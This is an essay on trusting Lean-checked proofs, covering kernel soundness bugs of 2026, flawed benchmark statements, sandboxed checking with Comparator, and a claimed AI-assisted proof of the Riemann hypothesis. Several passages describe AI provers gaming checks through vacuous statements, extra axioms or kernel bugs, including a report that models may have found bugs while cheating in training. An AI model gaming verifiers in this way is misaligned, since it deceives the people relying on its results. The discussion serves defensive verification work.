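As formalization gets faster, people are starting to check proofs before releasing them. *Computational Complexity* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released three results with Lean proofs in September 2026 but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished. Flyspeck, by contrast, ended 16 years after Hales and Ferguson completed their original proof.

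### When the prover's reputation does not matter

Unlike most referees, a kernel has no information about who wrote a proof. It applies the same rules to a Fields medallist, a student or a language model, so its verdict on a given proof object does not depend on the prover's skill or honesty.

This lets a project accept help from strangers. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend proved parts of the prime number theorem in Lean before a workshop at the Simons Foundation completed the proof in 2025. The organisers could use a volunteer's contribution without judging whether the volunteer was a good mathematician. In the same year, Lean FRO recorded that another Erdős problem had been solved by a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, one whose code people had an AI write.

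A reliable kernel also makes an unreliable prover useful. If only one in 1,000 of an AI system's proof attempts is correct, a pass from a checker that accepts 5% of wrong attempts is nearly worthless. But if a kernel wrongly accepted only one bad attempt in a million, an accepted proof would have a 99.9% chance of being correct. That rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured a kernel's error rate, but it shows why developers can let a system fail thousands of times. The failures use computing time, whereas sending them all to referees would overwhelm the referees.

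The kernel's check is only useful if the kernel receives the right statement and works as intended. A Lean script is a program, and a hostile one could interfere with Lean or with the user's computer before the kernel checks the proof. Lean's reference manual therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called Comparator. The person who wants to be convinced writes the theorem in one file, and the prover supplies a proof in another. Comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment and exports the proof object. Outside that environment, it confirms that the theorem is the one requested, and runs Lean's kernel, nanoda or both on the proof.

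## What still has to be trusted after a machine check

When Lean accepts a proof, readers can believe the theorem without trusting the proof's author. They still rely on five other things, any of which can fail even when the check passes.

| What people still trust | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The formal statement | It leaves out a condition, or includes conditions that nothing can meet |
| The definitions it uses | A term means something different from what readers expect |
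| The axioms | The proof assumes something false, or assumes the theorem itself |
| The kernel | A programming mistake lets an invalid step through |
| The software and hardware beneath the kernel | A memory or arithmetic fault changes the result of the check |

### Conditions that nothing can meet

Most theorems have the form "if certain conditions hold, a conclusion follows." If nothing can meet the conditions, the theorem is true whatever the conclusion is, because there is no case in which it could fail. "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is true for this reason. Mathematicians call such statements vacuous, and it is easy to write one in Lean by accident.

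Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found an example in an earlier version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. The problem involved the smallest period of a repeating sequence. For 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, … that is 3, because moving three places along always leads to the same number, and moving one or two places does not. The Lean version required *N* to be a period and no smaller natural number to be one. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and moving zero places always leads to the same number, so 0 counts as a period of every sequence and no positive *N* can be the smallest.

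A prover could therefore reach the problem's conclusion in a line or two without doing any combinatorics. It could also prove that 1 = 2 under the same conditions. The kernel and every other sound checker would correctly accept either proof, so running more checkers does not help. Restricting the smaller periods to those of at least 1 fixes the statement. The author could have found the mistake by trying to prove that one ordinary example, such as 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, … with *N* = 3, meets the conditions.

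Definitions can also change what a statement means. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, and so does dividing by zero. These conventions give every operation an answer and cause no contradictions, but they can surprise people. For example, *n* − 5 + 5 = *n* is false in Lean when *n* is the natural number 3, because 3 − 5 gives 0 and the left-hand side is then 5.

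Mathlib's definitions get a lot of testing because many people prove theorems with them, but an open problem may need definitions that Mathlib lacks. In the online discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, which Rute (2025) began, Joseph Myers pointed out that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's library of formalized open problems, had over 4,000 lines of supporting files that were not yet in Mathlib. He thought some of the definitions might need more basic theorems to show they were correct. If someone can prove the familiar facts about a concept from its new definition, the definition is more likely to be right.

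### An audit of formal statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI provers. Counting later versions and copies, there were 13 sets with about 10,000 problems. They wrote programs that look for risky patterns, such as a division, and try to prove each one safe, for instance by showing that the divisor is never zero. The programs flag a pattern only if that proof fails. Other programs search for a counterexample or for conditions that contradict one another.

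The programs produced 4,833 findings, most of them only warnings. In 398 cases (399 in the paper's results section), a program could certify the defect, for example by giving numbers for which the "theorem" is false. That is about 4% of the problems, but it is not an error rate, because several collections contain the same problems and some defects are therefore counted more than once. The programs also cannot detect when an otherwise good statement translates the wrong problem.

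People have to find mistakes of that kind, or ask a language model to look for them and then check its answers. One Lean statement included an inequality but left out the part of the question about when the two sides are equal. Another problem was wrong before anyone translated it. It gave the general solution of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. For *n* = 1 this gives *x* = 2, *u* = 1 and *y* = 5, but then the left side is 28 and the right side is 40. The correct formula swaps *x* and *u*, which gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 4 and makes both sides 16.

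Auditors can make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example of a missing condition, a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version does not require a vector space to have finite dimension. They say the theorem needs this condition, but it also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces if one accepts the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. The Lean version differs from the textbook exercise, but leaving out the condition does not make it false.

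Defective statements can raise or lower an AI system's score. A system can easily score a point on a vacuous statement, but it can't honestly prove a false one. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected some of the statements, they found some errors that would raise a score and others that would lower it.

They also discuss at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover from 2025, that were not proofs. A faulty Lean tactic could report success while leaving a gap, without the usual warning. The kernel had not checked a complete proof, so this was not a kernel bug. The developers have since fixed the tactic. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the bug affected versions before 4.20.0, but Niels Voss, in the discussion that Rute started, recalled that an earlier release, 4.13.0, had fixed it by accident. Voss added that a list of the axioms behind each proof would have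 exposed the gap.

### Who approves the statement?

The usual way to guard against a bad statement is to have someone other than the prover write or approve the statement in advance, in what Lean users call a challenge file. This works best for famous conjectures, because many people can examine one short file and everyone can then use it. Timothy Chow, another participant in the 2025 discussion, thought an ordinary lemma in a new preprint would be much harder to handle this way, because an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean version matched the one in the paper, even with a cooperative author.

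That is a serious limit, because most mathematical results are ones that few people have thought about. In February 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a Lean certificate may be worthless if an AI system wrote it without expert supervision, particularly if the system also wrote the statement being proved. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that the Lean catalogue OpenAI released with its machine-written manuscripts in October lists its own review status as unchecked.

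### Extra axioms

Lean has three standard axioms, and a proof can add others. An author might reasonably assume a published theorem that nobody has formalized yet. But a prover could also assume the theorem it is supposed to prove, and then prove it in one line. This is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Readers still have to check the list and decide whether to accept each axiom. Rute's rule of thumb is that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

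One shortcut lets Lean run compiled code and accept the answer without having the kernel repeat the calculation. This is faster, but it adds an axiom, and people have to trust the compiler as well. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that the company's staff, working with GPT-5.6, found a function for which the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers. From that contradiction they could "prove" Fermat's last theorem in a few lines. The extra axiom appeared in the proof's list of axioms, so anyone who checked the list would have known that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and finished the repair within five days.

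### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

In July 2026, people found that Lean's kernel could accept false proofs. A soundness bug like this usually makes it possible to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

The best-known case concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 goes to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with help from AI, that Lean's kernel accepted.

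According to De Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel was missing a check in its treatment of certain recursive data types. Lean normally catches such mistakes in definitions before they reach the kernel, so only a program that passes its definitions straight to the kernel could exploit the gap. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, and a new version of Lean came out the same day.

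This was the second of several such fixes that summer. The table lists the bugs that Lean's (2026) release notes describe most fully.

| Version and date | Fault | How people found or demonstrated it | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Missing check on one kind of declaration | Patrick Hulin found it with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator unaffected |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Missing check on certain recursive data types (the Collatz bug) | Kumar found it with help from AI | Comparator and lean4lean affected; nanoda free of this bug, but older versions had another |
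| 4.33.1, 21 August | Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | OpenAI's internal models produced a false proof | nanoda accepted a false proof; lean4lean probably unaffected |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Stored comparisons could change a later result | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported it using internal models, and an agent wrote two false proofs | nanoda rejected both |

Adding up the soundness bugs reported in each release would probably count some of them twice. The notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, label five faults as soundness bugs or issues, but two of those are the July bugs, which the developers had already fixed. Two of the five, the Collatz bug and one not in the table, affected Comparator. The notes for version 4.34.0, from September, mention three soundness issues that people found with AI adversarial testing. These may overlap with August's, since a trial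 release of 4.34.0 contains at least one kernel fix that also appeared in 4.33.1.

AI models played a part in all four cases in the table. People may not always have been looking for bugs when they found one. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* raises the possibility that some of OpenAI's models came across theirs while cheating during training.

The bugs should not much reduce confidence in Mathlib, because someone working honestly would be very unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug by chance. Lean's guidance calls a proof attempt honest if it aims for a valid proof, even if the code has mistakes. But the rate of accidental failures is a poor guide to the risk when a capable system is searching for a failure. In the formula for what a pass is worth, *e* could be almost zero for honest authors and quite large for a prover that has found a bug.

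The damage from a kernel bug is easier to correct than the damage from a refereeing error, because nobody can rerun a referee's judgement on every paper the referee has passed. Once developers fix the kernel, anyone can run old proofs through it again, and it will reject those that depended on the bug. Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests Lean checkers, estimates that the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib.

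### Faults beneath the kernel

A kernel is a program, so it relies on whatever manages its memory and does its arithmetic. The August release also fixed a fault in Lean's runtime, the software that supports Lean programs while they run. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a prover could use the fault to corrupt the kernel's memory and make it accept a contradiction. The same release required a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because older versions give wrong answers in rare cases.

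Verified software has the same weakness. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer ran a verified version of the zlib compression library on large numbers of test inputs and found a buffer overflow, in which a program goes past the memory set aside for it. The mistake was in Lean's runtime, so the proof could still be right about the program it described. Fetzer wrote about this gap between logic and a running machine in 1988.

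Checking a proof with different software is a good defence against software faults. The checker nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, so the August memory fault did not affect it. Checking a proof on a second computer, as the Flyspeck team did, also helps to rule out faulty hardware.

### What a second checker adds

If Comparator uses only Lean's own kernel, a bug in that kernel can defeat it, as the Collatz bug could. Lean's sample settings leave the second checker, nanoda, switched off. Comparator could also have bugs of its own. According to an early description preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, nobody had independently tested how well the tool withstood malicious input.

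Kumar's Collatz disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. This version checked the place that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developer had just fixed. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that people found both bugs at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

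De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs, and that users should keep both checkers up to date. The advice is good, but the August bug weakens his argument. A false proof that exploited Lean's faulty test for propositions also passed nanoda, so the same trick can sometimes get past both checkers. Programmers who write kernels independently can still misunderstand the same difficult rule, just as two referees can miss the same subtle error.

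The checker lean4lean is less independent than its separate code suggests. Mario Carneiro based it directly on the official kernel, and its Lean Kernel Arena entry says it "likely shares some implementation bugs". This made it vulnerable to the Collatz bug. Its more important purpose is to let people prove that a Lean checker follows Lean's rules. *Lean4Lean* reports that this work has exposed one soundness bug.

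Candle shows that such a proof is possible for a simpler logic. It is a version of HOL Light, and its developers proved, down to the machine code, that it produces only valid theorems. Relying on that result means trusting the proof assistant that checked it, the developers' description of the processor, and their formal statement of what a correct checker should do. Many people can examine all three once, but a mistake in the formal statement would be as hard to notice as a mistake in any other formal statement.

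Testing a checker takes much less work than proving it correct. By late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena was running more than 30 checkers, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda rejected every invalid proof, while some of the newer checkers accepted a few. Passing these tests shows only that a checker avoids the mistakes people thought to test for. In June the official kernel had mistakes for which nobody had yet written tests.

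### Should the kernel be smaller?

Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, responded to the Collatz episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He was careful not to gloat, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. But he complained that systems that store proof objects, such as Lean and Rocq, seem to put far too much into the kernel.

The factorial function shows the difference between Lean's kernel and HOL Light's. Two rules define it: 0! is 1, and (*n* + 1)! is (*n* + 1) × *n*!. Lean's kernel has built-in support for such definitions and can calculate that 5! is 120. As readers of Paulson's post explained on Hacker News, HOL Light's kernel does hardly any calculation. Code outside it has to show that a function obeying the two rules exists and then derive 5! = 120 from a few basic steps. If that code has a mistake, the derivation fails,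 but the kernel doesn't accept a false theorem.

Lean's record that summer gives Paulson's criticism a good deal of support. The Collatz bug and several other bugs involved the built-in treatment of recursive data types, which HOL Light keeps outside its kernel. But a smaller kernel would not have prevented the faults in memory management or GMP, and it can make long calculations very slow, as it did for Flyspeck. Some readers also defended the larger design because it lets people run the programs they verify.

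De Moura answered that the Collatz bug was a mistake in the code, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. Lean's developers promised more testing, extra defensive checks and more independent kernels. These should help, and they are much more practical than rebuilding Mathlib on new foundations. But they do not fully answer Paulson, because everyone who writes another kernel for Lean has to get the same complicated rules right.

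### Epoch's procedure for open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) combines several of these safeguards in a test for AI systems. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Erdős's problems. The test has 68 formal conjectures, and a system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

1. Bloom chooses the problems. Fifty of the Lean statements come from Formal Conjectures, where he picks the version that best represents the problem if there are several. Software translates the other 18, and he compares each translation with the original.
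2. The AI system works in an isolated environment without a network connection. It can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on a problem.
3. Only the text of its Lean proof leaves that environment. The system could alter its own copy of Lean or Mathlib, but this would not affect the check.
4. In a second environment, Comparator builds the proof from a clean copy of Lean. It requires the theorem, and every definition on which the theorem depends, to be identical to the trusted version.
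5. Comparator rejects any axiom beyond the standard three. This rules out the compiler shortcut, as well as proofs that leave a gap.
6. Comparator runs the whole submission through Lean's kernel, because the system may have avoided the kernel while building its own copy.

Of the five AI systems Adamczewski and Bloom tested, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two out of 68, and the other four scored zero. The researchers list the kernel, Comparator and its isolated environment as the parts that people still have to trust.

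The statements also have to be trusted. When a system can either prove or disprove a conjecture, a mistake in the statement can make either task easier, since a vacuous statement is easy to prove and one with a missing condition may be easy to disprove. With only two successes, experts can reread both statements closely. Adamczewski and Bloom call an accepted proof "definitive", which is a little strong given that two of the summer's bugs could have let a false proof through Comparator. Running nanoda as a second kernel would take them very little extra work, and it would have caught at least some of the false proofs that Lean's own kernel accepted.

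## Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Epoch's procedure can show that an AI system has proved a conjecture even if nobody understands the proof. How much that matters depends on what a proof is for. Some mathematicians mainly want a proof to certify a statement so that others can rely on it, while others mainly want it to pass on ideas. They argued about this in the 1990s, when people still wrote the proofs. The question became much more practical in November 2026, when a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis and nobody could explain why the proof worked.

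### The argument in the 1990s

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn argued for certification in a 1993 article for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. They worried about colleagues who announced results based on intuition and left the proofs for later. In their account, mathematicians first speculate and then prove, and proof makes results reliable as experiment does in physics. They argued that if whoever speculates also gets the credit for the theorem, nobody has much reason to do the slow work of proving it, and others cannot tell which results are safe to build on. One of their examples was William Thurston, who had announced a major theorem about three-dimensional shapes without publishing a full proof. They wanted mathematicians to label speculative work clearly and to reserve a large share of the credit for whoever supplies the proof. They agreed that looking for a proof often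 produces new ideas, but treated this as a by-product.

Thurston replied in 1994 that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics. His main evidence was his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved a string of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book, and wrote them up for experts. Within a few years most people had left the subject. Some had heard that he was about to finish it, and newcomers could use little of what was in his papers. With the theorem Jaffe and Quinn complained about, he instead spent years explaining his way of thinking in lectures and notes, and many other mathematicians took the subject further. *Mathematics in the age of AI* quotes his measure of success, whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

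The foliation theorems had proofs, so they met Jaffe and Quinn's standard, but mathematicians still left the field. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that reliable theorems are not enough to keep mathematicians working in a field. It does not resolve the worry about credit.

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav went further and imagined a machine, PYTHIAGORA, that could instantly and infallibly determine whether a mathematical statement was true. He thought mathematicians who relied on it instead of proving things would lose most of what they value, because proofs do more than certify statements. They contain the methods, concepts and connections of mathematics, and a theorem is more like a headline. Rav's example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved it, but people who tried had invented methods that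 number theorists now use widely. If the machine had confirmed the conjecture in 1900, mathematicians might never have invented those methods.

Rav underrates how useful PYTHIAGORA would be. A mathematician could ask it about every lemma in a plan before spending a year trying to prove one, and Voevodsky could have learned in a second that his 1991 theorem was false. A Lean proof gives people more than PYTHIAGORA would, because it contains a complete derivation that they can study step by step.

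### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Formalizing a proof can help people understand it. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the two specialists who went to Kyoto to examine Mochizuki's proof, challenged Lean users to formalize a theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved. Their new approach to analysis, which treats the real numbers with the tools of algebra, depended on it. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof and could hardly keep all of it in his head. He suspected that nobody else had dared to check the details.

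A team led by Johan Commelin verified the part that worried Scholze in about six months and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022) calls the episode a big public relations win for Lean. The proof was right apart from small slips, and Scholze said he had also learned what made it work. He had never understood why the argument had to leave the real numbers for a different number system. The team had to formalize a lot of convex geometry for one lemma, and this made him realize that changing number systems turned a problem about non-convex shapes into one about convex shapes. Commelin also found a simpler replacement for one of the proof's most complex ingredients.

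All this happened because people wrote the Lean code. They had to break the argument into pieces and ask Scholze what each piece was for, and he had to think of answers. An AI system that formalized the same theorem overnight would produce the same certificate without anyone asking him these questions.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and the function extends naturally to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all its other zeros have real part ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a smooth estimate. If Riemann was right, the primes are, roughly, spread as evenly as they could be.

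On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* dates the start of serious work to 6 October and the breakthrough to 15 November. A day later they had also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which carry similar information about, for example, the primes that end in 7.

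Alpöge only hints at the method in his announcement, which thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length. He describes the argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, even if each root is counted as many times as it repeats. So if the polynomial has a five-fold root at every point of a set, that set has at most 20 points. Mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says that Claude proposed imitating repeated roots with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts, and that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him.

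Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. His four-page note estimated that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted three days later that this number was a joke and that most of the code was probably unnecessary. It gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his more serious admission that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

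### What the checks established

Mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of this importance, as Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), but checking this one took a day. In a joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), members of the Lean and Mathlib communities certified four things. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

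1. Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.
2. Alpöge's library compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The theorem in the library is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools, one of them Comparator, compared the theorem with a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported version, which could not run any malicious code.

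The statement is short enough for a number theorist to check in a few minutes. In Mathlib it amounts to the claim that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½. The condition about 1 is harmless. It is there because Lean assigns the zeta function a value at 1, as it does to a division by zero, although mathematicians leave both undefined. Mathlib's experts had settled on this statement before Alpöge had a proof, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the problem easier.

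Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the most detailed record of the checks. According to HeadTopics' account, nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and a newer checker, con-leche, in just over three. He also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a good way to look for a faulty definition, because a theorem about the wrong function would probably not imply them.

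Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo. He compiled every module, rechecked them all with Lean's kernel, confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and ran nanoda on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which they depend. He found no errors. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, and Claude had helped write the proof. This would be worrying if his were the only checks, but he published his scripts and other people got the same results without him.

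Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. This does not cover the possibility that the theorem was stated incorrectly, but that is very unlikely here. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. It would be very hard to find a refereed paper with stronger evidence for its result.

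The same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo was working on a different proof, which Masullo had developed without AI over many years. The manuscript has about 940 pages and, by Masullo's own account, is far from ready. Mathematicians accepted Alpöge's proof, which is tens of thousands of pages long, while they were still working through Masullo's. But if Masullo's proof holds up, he will be able to explain it.

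### What people could use at once

For years mathematicians have published theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, under this assumption, a standard formula gives the number of primes below *x* with an error of less than √*x* × ln *x* / (8π), once *x* is at least 2,657. For *x* = 10⁴⁰ there are about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes, too many for anyone ever to count, and the formula is off by at most 4 × 10²⁰, less than one part in 10¹⁷. In the same year Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, with a guarantee that depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. (A slower test has had an unconditional guarantee since 2002.) Both hypotheses became theorems in November, which made Schoenfeld's bound and Miller's guarantee unconditional without anyone having to understand the proof.

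HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises a series of interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement. The interviewers asked mathematicians how they would feel about a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human could understand. Ken Ono, a mathematician and founding member of the AI company Axiom, estimated that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the hypothesis. Leonardo de Moura thought such a proof would be a great achievement as long as several kernels agreed, and that researchers could then study it piece by piece. Jordan Ellenberg said he would not count 20 billion tokens of unreadable Lean as a proof of the hypothesis for himself.

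There is also evidence that other provers can build on machine-written proofs. Kevin Buzzard, who led the human effort to formalize Fermat's last theorem, said of Claude's version that such work is now "robust enough to be built upon" (TechRadar, *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*). That proof contains about 29,500 theorems, many of which rest on earlier ones Claude had proved. It would have taken years if a person had needed to understand each layer before Claude could build on it.

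So De Moura is right about direct consequences. But mathematicians had believed the Riemann hypothesis for decades, and the news that it is true surprised almost nobody. Daniel Litt said in the same interviews that a proof too complex for anyone to follow would raise his confidence in something he already believed but would not change his working life very much.

### What nobody understood

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Not knowing why matters most to people who want a slightly different theorem. The fraction 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, which repeats every six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7. Nobody had proved that infinitely many primes likewise have the longest cycle possible for them. In 1967 Christopher Hooley showed that they do if a version of the Riemann hypothesis holds for certain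 number systems larger than the fractions. Alpöge's theorems do not cover that version. He expects his method to extend to it, but the certificate doesn't help anyone judge whether he is right, because that requires knowing which steps of the argument depend on working with ordinary whole numbers.

Terence Tao had also hoped that the proof would supply new ideas. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, he said that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Rav made a similar argument about Goldbach's conjecture. If Alpöge and Claude found such a connection, it is somewhere in the 17 million lines, and mathematicians will gain little from it until someone extracts it.

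Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the argument on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later, both written with help from several AI systems. He derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about sums over powers of primes, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. These hypotheses contain the hardest parts of the argument, and he does not fully prove any of them, although he works out the simplest case in full.

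On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released two much shorter Lean proofs of the same theorems. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, roughly 230 times fewer than the original. Rubinstein ran Comparator on the shortest version with six kernels, and all six accepted it within five hours. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, had predicted that people working together could bring a readable proof below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. At 45 lines to a page, 76,000 lines would fill about 1,700 pages, though a page of Lean is much harder to read than a page of prose.

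Litt distinguishes proofs that people cannot follow because they are badly explained from proofs that are too complicated to follow in a lifetime. The speed of this shortening and an earlier case both suggest that much of the difficulty comes from bad explanation. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could condense the argument to half a page. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with many of its ideas before without putting them together. The proof of the full hypothesis may be harder to understand, but it seems too early to assume that people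 never will understand it.

### From a solution to a standard theory

Tao derives five stages by starting with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and asking what could go wrong. The solutions might be false, so people have to verify them. A verified proof might be incomprehensible, so someone has to explain it. Even a readable proof achieves little unless other mathematicians take it up and eventually make it part of the standard theory. The Riemann proof went through the early stages at very different speeds.

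| Tao's stage | The Riemann proof in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Solution | Alpöge and Claude had it by 16 November |
| Verification | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November |
| Clear communication | Alpöge had published no paper, and Rubinstein's guide was a working draft |
| Acceptance by mathematicians | Experts accepted the theorem, but few could judge the ideas |
| Place in the standard theory | Hardly possible until people understand the argument |

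Explaining the proof is hard partly because the code gives readers so few clues about which steps are difficult. Tao points out that human authors leave traces of their own difficulties, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and that readers can use these to decide where to slow down. An AI system may write the routine steps and the hard ones with equal polish. The referee who opened a 70-page paper at page 37 knew where the crucial step had to be, but nobody could do the same with 175,187 modules.

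Tao's rule is that a result should stay unpublished until its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof that no human can explain "incomplete", even if a machine has verified it. That word seems wrong, because specialists who called the classification of finite simple groups incomplete could name the missing part, and nothing is missing from Alpöge's derivation. Tao's rule makes more sense as a policy for journals, because it gives authors a reason to explain what they have found.

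The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on its website on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two more years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it cannot consider awarding the prize for Alpöge's proof before late 2028. The wait normally gives people time to find mistakes, but in this case they are more likely to need it to work out what the proof says.

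Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that mathematicians should give a new "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit they have given to proofs of open problems. Without that credit, nobody may bother to explain a proof after a machine has produced it, much as Jaffe and Quinn feared that nobody would write a proof after a speculator had taken the credit for the theorem.

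### What someone overseeing an AI system needs

Someone overseeing an AI system often only wants to know whether they can rely on something it has made. Certification is enough if they can state exactly what they need, someone other than the AI system has approved the formal statement, and the decision depends on nothing else. For example, if an AI system writes a compression program and proves that decompressing a file always returns the original, the user doesn't need to know how the program finds patterns. The Riemann hypothesis meets these conditions unusually well because thousands of people already agreed on what it meant.

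Most claims about AI systems, such as "this system will not deceive its users", have no agreed formal statement. Choosing one for that claim would require a good understanding of the system and of deception. Understanding the proof can help expose a badly chosen statement. Anyone who read the two-line proof of the faulty CombiBench problem would have noticed that it used no combinatorics, but the same mistake could easily have gone unnoticed in a proof 17 million lines long.

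When circumstances change, an overseer also needs to know why the proof works. If the compression program's proof assumes that only one user writes to a file at a time, the certificate doesn't cover two users writing at once. Someone who understands the proof can tell whether that assumption is essential, much as a number theorist who understood Alpöge's argument could tell whether it extends to Hooley's problem.

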